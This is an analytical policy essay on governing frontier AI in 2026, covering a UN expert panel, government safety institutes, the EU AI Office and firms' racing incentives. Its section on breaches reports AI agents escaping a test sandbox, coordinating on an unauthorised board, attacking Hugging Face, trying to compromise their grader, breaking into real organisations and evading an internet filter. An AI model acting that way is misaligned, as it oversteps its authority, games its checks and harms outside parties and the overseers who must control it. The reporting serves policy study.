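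The consensus had broken by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's first forty members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. American experts sit on the panel, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has rejected its authority in advance. If the panel reported that some capability was too dangerous to develop, the US government could dismiss the finding as the work of a body it had voted against.

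A panel that is barred from making recommendations can still be useful. Governments accept a shared statement of facts more easily when it does not tell them what to do, and a finding can embarrass a minister even without a recommendation. But a panel also needs existing limits that governments can adjust, as the ozone treaty shows. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments set limits on ozone-depleting gases and agreed to review them regularly in the light of scientific assessments. As evidence of the damage grew, they tightened the limits and then phased out most of the gases. The UN panel on AI reports to a dialogue that has set no limits, so governments have none to adjust.

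In Peter Haas's terms, these panels give scientists standing but no administrative power. Wiesner and his colleagues gained influence by advising one government that could act on their recommendations. Forty part-time experts advising every government at once are in a weaker position, and one of the two governments that matter most opposed their appointment.

### What scientists gain, and what they can withhold

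Scientists who believe that uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe have the same interest in restraint as everyone else who would suffer from it. Unlike the public, they have also staked their reputations on the warning. A limit would vindicate them, as would further incidents, though none of them wants the harm those would cause. This gives them a personal incentive to support limits, but only scientists who believe the danger is real have it.

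Some of the scientists' other interests favour safety work without limits on AI development. The contributors in Singapore wanted to encourage private and public investment in safety research, and the participants in the first of the International Dialogues asked for a third of developers' research budgets to go to it. Both requests would bring money to the signatories' own field. That is not improper, but researchers would benefit from the funding even if no government ever limited AI development. Some safety research also requires studying the most capable models, so limits on those models would leave the researchers who do it with less to study.

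Scientists' dependence on companies matters more. Frontier AI companies employ many of the best researchers and decide which outsiders may examine their models closely, so academics who want to study the newest systems have to ask firms whose plans they might oppose. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, but few researchers are in a position to do the same earlier in their careers. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists secure access for independent evaluators among its priorities, which implies that evaluators do not reliably have it now.

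Before the Second World War, physicists held the knowledge of nuclear fission themselves, and Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their results secret so that Germany could not use them. Hatz cites one study that concludes Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, and another scholar who thinks Soviet spying shows how badly even wartime secrecy worked. AI scientists at universities are in a weaker position than Szilard, since companies do much of the most advanced work and already keep it secret. The researchers who could withhold that work are the companies' own employees, whose collective letters are a separate source of pressure.

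Scientists outside the companies can offer something more useful, a trusted way to check an agreement. In 1986 the American government opposed a nuclear test ban and would not have sent its own seismologists to Kazakhstan to help show that one was feasible. A private organisation could go, and its data were public. American and Chinese university researchers could do something similar for AI by jointly testing a method for confirming how much computing power a training run had used, perhaps on an academic cluster with nothing secret on it. Bucknall and colleagues thought verification was one of the safer areas for rivals to work on together. Such a trial would not itself limit AI development, but it would weaken the argument that limits are impossible because nobody could check them.

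Open disagreement among AI scientists reduces all of this leverage, because a government that prefers not to act can cite a Turing Award winner who agrees with it. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the October letter, but LeCun did not. Reuters reports that he thinks the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential danger from AI. By Peter Haas's definition, AI scientists as a whole are therefore a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share neither beliefs about causes nor a test that would settle the disagreement.

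Adler's history gives some reason not to make too much of this. The arms controllers never won over those who thought a nuclear war winnable, and their ideas became policy because presidents found them more useful than the alternative. LeCun's position is also compatible with much of the October letter. If the incidents were engineering failures, an engineer would prescribe containment standards and a register of incidents, like those in aviation. He and Hinton could support the same rules for different reasons. But LeCun's diagnosis does not support a limit on capability, because he thinks a better-built system would solve the problem.

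Scientists who agree about the danger of AI still disagree about what to do. Knopf's work on how leaders learn about nuclear weapons suggests that such disagreement doesn't show the alarm is premature, as some critics believe. He separates factual learning, about what the weapons do, from inferential learning, about what policy should follow. People who fully agreed about the effects of a hydrogen bomb variously favoured abolition, stable deterrence or superiority. In 1946 American officials and scientists who understood the danger well proposed that an international authority should own all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the version that reached the United Nations, known as the Baruch Plan, and Hatz cites an analysis that blames the suspicion that it would lock in American dominance. The first limit on testing came in 1963 and the limit on missile defences in 1972,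 once enough people on both sides had drawn similar inferences from facts they had long accepted.

AI scientists may have less time than nuclear scientists did. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a warning from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may have changed before negotiators finish. Scientists therefore have a reason to work on verification and the wording of possible limits before governments ask for them, as the arms controllers of the 1950s did. When governments did want a treaty on missile defence, experts could give them a worked-out argument for one.

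## Government safety institutes and the European AI Office

Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit. Their staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, and tell governments what those models can do. These testers are officials, unlike the scientists who signed the Beijing red lines. Ernst Haas expected officials to push integration along as their own responsibilities grew. A safety institute might likewise start with tests and then ask for a say in how governments respond to bad results.

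### What an official body needs in order to grow

Five assets help an official body widen its remit. Legal powers let it act without asking permission each time. Its own source of money protects it from governments that dislike its findings. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, for example, collected a levy on output directly from firms. A right to make proposals lets it put ideas to ministers without being asked. Governments come to it for advice when it has information that others lack. Clients who depend on its work will defend it and ask it to do more.

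Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the strongest of the national institutes, but it has no legal powers. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the firms that develop the most powerful models, and *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie, 2026) was still calling for it two years later. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the state to license frontier developers, claims that ministers also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

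The institute has money, but ministers set the amount and could cut it. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, put its funding at £100 million until 2030. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

AISI's best asset is information. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of its own tests, and some companies told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on cyber defence, helps AISI design tests and acts on the results, and charities in several countries use its testing software.

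The American counterpart has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST, the centre's parent agency and the government's standards body, sets out its mandate on a page titled with its current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also assesses models from America's adversaries, and has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Unlike Haas's officials, who promoted common rules, it has orders to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of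 American technologies by foreign governments".

Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks the American government lacks the capacity to handle the most extreme threats. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre with its own secure computing facilities.

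AI companies once publicly supported the centre. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to establish the institute in law before the end of the year. Congress did not do so. The companies' earlier letter, in July, had praised the institute as a place to develop voluntary standards that would make customers more confident about adopting AI. The companies wanted an institute that would test AI, and nothing in their argument for it implied a limit on what they could build.

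The other national institutes have fewer resources. When CFG compared them, Canada's institute had 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the budgets of Japan's and France's were unclear. Singapore's institute had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses, but most were still hiring. Only the European AI Office could enforce a law.

| | Legal powers | Budget | Right to propose | Information others lack | Dependent clients |
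|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Largest of the national institutes, but ministers set it | Advice only, with a direct line to the prime minister | Strong, as long as companies and Washington allow access | Cyber security centre, ministries, outside testers |
| US centre | None | About $10 million a year | Advice only, with orders to oppose foreign regulation | Potentially the strongest, since the leading companies are American | Federal agencies, companies that want voluntary standards |
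| Other national institutes | None when founded | Small or unclear | Advice only | Little on frontier models | Few |
| European AI Office | Can demand information, restrict sales and fine | Part of the EU budget | Belongs to the Commission, which drafts EU law | A legal right to it, only recently in force | Few, since companies mostly meet it as a regulator |

### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched an international network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It first met in San Francisco that November. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not belong, although *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists the Chinese AI Safety Network among the bodies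 that may play a similar role. CSIS recommended the network to American readers partly as a way to extend American leadership and to work alongside the European AI Office while that office wrote rules for American firms. Those are reasons to form an alliance, but they do not address the rivalry with China.

The members first worked together on testing. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A later exercise covered ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In July 2025 the members tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. These tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*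 (2025) by NAAIMES (the network's current initials). Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work, which aimed to build better shared methods. Much of what the institutes learned was about their own procedures, such as how much an agent's score depends on how many attempts it gets.

These results are useful for anyone who hopes to write a treaty, because two governments that get different scores from the same model cannot agree that it has crossed a line. But the results are about measurement, and the network has moved further in that direction. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the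 change as a matter of long-term priorities and the pace of the technology, and described public trust as vital to AI adoption. Two months later, NIST (2026) reported that the American centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Within a single year, the British government, the American government and the network had all dropped the word "safety". Haas describes officials expanding their mandate, but in this case governments narrowed it.

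The network published its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a manual for outside testers who run existing tests that a computer can mark. It takes them through the job in order:

1. Decide why the evaluation is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
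2. Choose tests that are neither so easy that every leading model gets top marks nor so widely published that the model may have seen the answers in training.
3. Fix the procedure, so that scores from different models are comparable.
4. Draw out the model's best performance, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.
5. Check the automated marking against human judgement on a sample.

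The manual does not cover tests of agents, of a model's safeguards, or of how likely a model is to misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. The members intend to cover agents next and say they may cover the other topics in later publications. The manual also does not explain how to interpret results, so a tester can use it to measure how well a model answers graduate-level science questions, but not to decide what score should worry a government.

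The joint exercises, the San Diego discussions and this manual neither set nor propose a limit on development, though some people had hoped for one. CFG noted that governments and companies at the 2024 Seoul summit had agreed to develop shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, and to confirm them in Paris the following February. The Paris summit ended without them. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had urged members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say which capabilities would make them take precautions.

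The closest the members have come to setting a threshold is a note by the French institute on setting priorities when time and money are short. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the note advises evaluators to first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. An institute that took this advice seriously would have to ask its government to name those results in advance. Those results would then be a threshold, though the French institute intended the advice for testers with tight budgets.

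### Who decides what the British institute may test

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a group of approved partners. AISI, the British institute, had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American firms. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

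Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also wrote that AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies every day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The American government's part became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The aim was to secure American systems first. A senior official said in the report that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request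 the next day. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

Accounts differ on whether the request caused the refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, while Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, following Politico, says only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Either way, Anthropic had a reason to be careful, because in June the government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two of its models.

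Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. Narayan announced the news in London the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. In an interview carried by NDTV Profit, a Bloomberg reporter asked him how long the arrangement would last. He replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

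The institute could do very little in those six weeks because it had no law to invoke against Anthropic and no standing in Washington. Its director could explain the situation to Parliament, and a minister then had to obtain access as a favour from another government. Either the company that owns a model or the government with jurisdiction over that company can therefore cut off the institute's information. This is the reverse of what Haas described, where firms depended on decisions by the common body. Moravcsik's account fits better, since two national governments settled the matter between themselves.

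The fear of losing access does not seem to have stopped the institute from reporting risks. By 1 December it had published alarming results on OpenAI's newest models, and its directors had written to warn the prime minister that control might not keep pace with capability. Advising its government to restrict the American companies would be a harder test, because those companies supply the models.

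### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is the only member of the network that belongs to a supranational body, the European Commission. The Commission alone can enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information from a company, evaluate its models and require it to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict sales of a model in the EU or order the company to withdraw it, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

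The strictest duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not cap the amount of computation used in training, so a company that meets these duties may train a model a thousand times larger.

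The Commission can move the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also designate models below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. These powers let officials extend their own supervision without a new law, which is as close as any AI body comes to the "inherently expansive" mission Haas described. The Commission can also propose new laws, but it can use that power to loosen regulation as well as tighten it. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI.

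Until August 2026 the Office's main instrument was a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, which is closer to capability restraint than anything from the institutes' network. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Office has to judge afterwards whether the criteria and the evidence are good enough.

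The use of fines will take longer to assess. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, thirteen months after opening the cases.

These powers depend on access to the European market. The Act applies when a company offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and it exempts earlier research and development. If the company intends to sell the model in Europe, the Commission's guidance also covers the period from the start of the main training run. But a company could train a more capable model in Texas or Hangzhou, keep it away from European customers and use it privately to write code or design its successor, and the Office would have no authority over it. Companies can also leave Europe out of a launch, as Meta did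 in 2024 with versions of its Llama models that could interpret images. The threat of exclusion matters to a company that wants to sell to 450 million Europeans, but it matters less to one that thinks it is in a race for something worth more than the European market.

The EU's AI Act applies equally to American and Chinese models sold in Europe. This gives the European AI Office legal authority over developers from both rival states, which no national institute has, but that authority covers only their European sales. The American centre's instructions to oppose foreign regulation seem aimed at laws like this one.

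CFG doubted in 2024 that one office could be both a trusted tester and a regulator. It pointed out that the Office still had no head for its safety unit more than a hundred days after its launch, while the British institute had recruited researchers from leading companies within its first three months. The Office had powers that the British institute lacked, but not enough expertise. The network could help close that gap. According to a note in its manual, the European code requires companies' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, the same qualities the manual teaches testers to check for. Methods that ten governments agreed on as a technical matter could therefore become the standard in a European enforcement case, which would be a modest form of spillover.

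### What testers gain, and what their results could lead to

Safety institutes gain staff, money and influence when there is more testing to do, but not when models are less capable. CSIS compared safety work to car brakes, which let people drive faster, and quoted Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the American institute, saying that safety "promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". Governments have funded institutes on this argument, so an institute that argued for slower development would weaken the case for its own budget. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the British institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

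Some of the institutes' findings could encourage racing. AISI reported that two recent Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities that leading closed models had had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials who favour restraint can use these figures to argue that dangerous abilities spread quickly, while those who oppose it can use them to argue that the United States has no time to slow down.

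A better reason to expect institutes to want limits is that limits need inspectors. If governments agreed that no company could release a model with certain abilities, somebody would have to measure those abilities, and the institutes are the obvious candidates. They would gain legal powers, guaranteed access and a permanent purpose. Haas's officials had the same kind of interest. But any rule that requires inspection would serve this interest, and a duty to submit models for testing would do so without restraining anyone.

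Even institutes that never ask for limits may make them possible, because governments can use their test results to set thresholds. A minister cannot ban "dangerous" models, but can ban models that pass a defined test for dangerous capabilities. Once a public body reports that models are passing that test, the government has to explain why it is doing nothing, and Lindberg's logic would apply.

For its latest tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that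 both Astra models AISI tested succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The institute described its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do.

The government responded by strengthening defences. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take systems off the internet where they could, fix weaknesses within hours and disconnect old equipment. It also cautioned that the simulation had no human defenders and that the testers had switched off the models' usual safeguards, so the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. This response is sensible, but it also gives ministers grounds to wait. Test results can create pressure to act without determining what a government does, and a government can defend its own networks without an agreement with Washington or Beijing.

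The speed of progress is another difficulty. The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100 percent between one generation of models and the next. A limit tied to this test would have constrained nobody in the spring but stopped the leading company in the autumn. Companies would fight such a rule, and governments would be tempted to move the threshold once it began to constrain anyone. Thresholds are easier to agree on before any model is close to them, so institutes would have to build tests well ahead of the models, but AISI's hardest test was useful only once.

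### Britain's plan for the G20

The British institute has nevertheless come closer than any other to Haas's active official. On 29 November 2026 its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the prime minister a letter, which the government published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They said they were highly uncertain about the pace of progress, but warned that on the current course AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

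Burnham used the warning before a committee of MPs that same day. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of leading economies in 2027, and he said controlling AI would be the presidency's main goal. He wants leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists the compact's four principles as human control over AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit. The Associated Press gives the fourth as keeping the technology away from "bad actors". Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

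None of the principles limits how capable a model may be. But Burnham said that Britain would seek human control "at every level" of AI development, and he was worried about AI that builds better AI without people. If governments took those words literally, they would have to forbid companies from handing the design of new models to AI systems. That would be capability restraint, similar to the first of the Beijing red lines. They would more likely only require a person to sign off on each stage, which changes little if that person cannot follow the work.

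The plan does give the institute a task that the network never gave it. Before the G20 meets in Miami, AISI is due to publish proposals for international technical standards, and discussion will start from them. This right to propose is limited, and the government can ignore the result. In Miami, AISI's staff may briefly have the kind of influence that Moravcsik thought outsiders could have, although they work for one of the governments at the table.

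The G20 has one advantage over the network, since the United States and China both belong to it. But its members act by consensus, and their declarations are not binding. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham hopes to act as an "honest broker" between the powers, but Britain lost access to Anthropic's model for weeks because of an American request. The G20 also has no permanent staff, so when the British presidency ends, the work passes to the next host. That is due to be South Korea, which belongs to the network and has its own safety institute.

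## Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies decide which models to train and when to release them, so they could slow AI development without persuading anybody else. In 2026 the heads of several of them said that the race was moving too fast, and two of the companies paused some of their work for weeks at a time. They also kept releasing more capable models. These positions can be consistent, because a company can gain from a limit that binds every company but lose from the same limit if it binds only itself.

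### A game for two firms

Suppose that two firms each choose between restraint and racing, and value the outcomes by whatever mixture of profit and position they care about. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use these payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* to illustrate a view they reject, that a country should race to build AI as capable as the best humans before its rivals do. For their illustration, only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

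The danger of racing can enter the game as an expected loss, L. This is the chance that racing causes a serious accident, multiplied by what the accident would cost the firm that raced. One firm's payoffs are then:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 4 − L | 2 − L |

If the rival restrains, restraint is the better reply when 3 is more than 4 − L, which means when L is above 1. If the rival races, restraint is better only when 0 is more than 2 − L, which means when L is above 2. The outcome therefore depends on the size of the expected loss:

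- When L is below 1, each firm races whatever the other does. With L at 0.5, both race and get 1.5 each, although both would get 3 under a rule that held them back. Each firm would vote for that rule, and each would break an unenforced promise to behave as if the rule existed.
- When L is between 1 and 2, each firm restrains if it expects the other to restrain, and races if it expects the other to race.
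- When L is above 2, each firm restrains even if the other races.

In the game's middle range, restraint is the better choice for a firm if it puts the chance that its rival will also show restraint above 2 − L. That threshold is 50 per cent when L is 1.5 and 80 per cent when L is 1.2. Other payoffs would change these thresholds.

Uncertainty about the danger makes trust harder to build. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped paying to prevent a disaster once they were unsure where the danger point lay. Each player held back because they expected the others to. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies would state in advance what they would do if certain things happened, so that each could see the others' plans. The registry would help firms in the middle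 range, but not firms whose expected loss is below 1, because they would race even against a rival they trusted.

L includes only the firm's own losses, such as lost customers, lawsuits and a lower share price. Harm to everyone else doesn't count unless the law makes the firm pay for it. Even then, shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $100 billion caused an accident that did $1 trillion in damage, its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of that. A firm can therefore estimate its own risk correctly and still race far more than the public would want.

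The game also assumes that a firm that restrains is safe from its rival's accidents. Suppose instead that one reckless firm is enough to cause a catastrophe that hits both. A firm that restrains against a racing rival then gets −L, while a firm that races gets 2 − L, so racing is better however large the loss. Restraint is still the best reply to restraint when L is above 1. The head of an AI company who sincerely fears a catastrophe could then want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone.

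Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing underrate its dangers, which include war to stop a rival from winning and loss of control over AI. They also think these supporters wrongly treat the opponent's choice as fixed, when one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. They write mainly about states, but companies also watch each other, and a company that visibly restrains itself might persuade a rival to do the same.

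Real competitors are rarely equal. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that allows for a gap between leader and follower. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. According to the article, that outcome disappears if the follower fears a catastrophe more, but cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

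### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind what those models required. The promise applied whatever rivals did, which makes sense in the game only for a firm whose expected loss is above 2. Anthropic later added an exception, which Mengesha notes allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them.

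The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company committed instead to publishing safety plans, which it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular risk reports. Outsiders can learn from these what Anthropic is doing, but neither obliges it to stop.

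The game would predict the condition about a lead. A company far ahead loses little by pausing, because its rival cannot use the time to overtake it, so for that company the payoff of 0 rises toward 3. The change shows that Anthropic's promise to act alone did not survive close competition, which is a reason for outsiders to discount similar promises from other companies. It doesn't show that Anthropic's managers came to fear AI less.

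### Breaches and pauses

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and they tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

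Other companies had similar trouble on a smaller scale. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. The Anadolu news agency reported that one model published a malicious software package, which ran on fifteen systems. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.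 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses cost the companies time. A company that has just lost control of its agents has reason to raise its estimate of L, since another incident could cost it customers and invite investigations. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and none made its pause depend on what a rival did. OpenAI's condition for resuming was its own confidence in new safeguards. By November, thezvi's weekly newsletter was listing GPT-6.2 Astra among OpenAI's new releases (*AI #195*). A company that pauses to fix its own safety problems does not necessarily want the whole industry to slow down.

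### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed some support for binding limits. In June 2026, he asked for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

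In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand it. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

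Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He wrote that the models of 2026 were worth studying, and that even one or two extra years spent making them behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to do this and having outsiders confirm that they had done it. He did not mean stopping training or technical progress.

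His plan would first place evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, inside each company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that they would get a desk, a badge, a company computer, access to staff, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with something as narrow as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and possibly extending to a full pause.

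The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was admitting the evaluators. Infobae's reporter observed that this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down. Slowing down would depend on the other companies and on the American government allowing them to coordinate. The game also predicts this division. A company loses little ground in the race by admitting evaluators, so it can promise that unconditionally, but a slower pace is worth having only if others slow down as well.

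The heads of rival companies replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said that his company would also admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support as well. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then added that research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This takes back most of what he had agreed to, because if AI is speeding up its own development inside the companies, delaying the release of models to customers does not slow that process.

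Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry did not need to slow down together and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He offered his own company's caution as a reason to do without a common limit. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed a general aim but did not name a limit, a date or a law in their replies.

Amodei was more specific on 30 November, eleven days or so after Anthropic's shares began trading. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, summarises the five principles:

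1. Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it, before they use it internally and before they release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a tester it has approved, must examine the models, and the authorities can stop training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Companies must admit independent evaluators and give them access close to that of employees.
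4. After a large advance in capability, a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successors, and the authorities can extend the wait.
5. Models above certain levels of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities can block those that do not.

The waiting period is a form of capability restraint because it directly limits the pace of development. The powers to stop training go further than anything the safety institutes have asked for. Amodei did not propose a general halt, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

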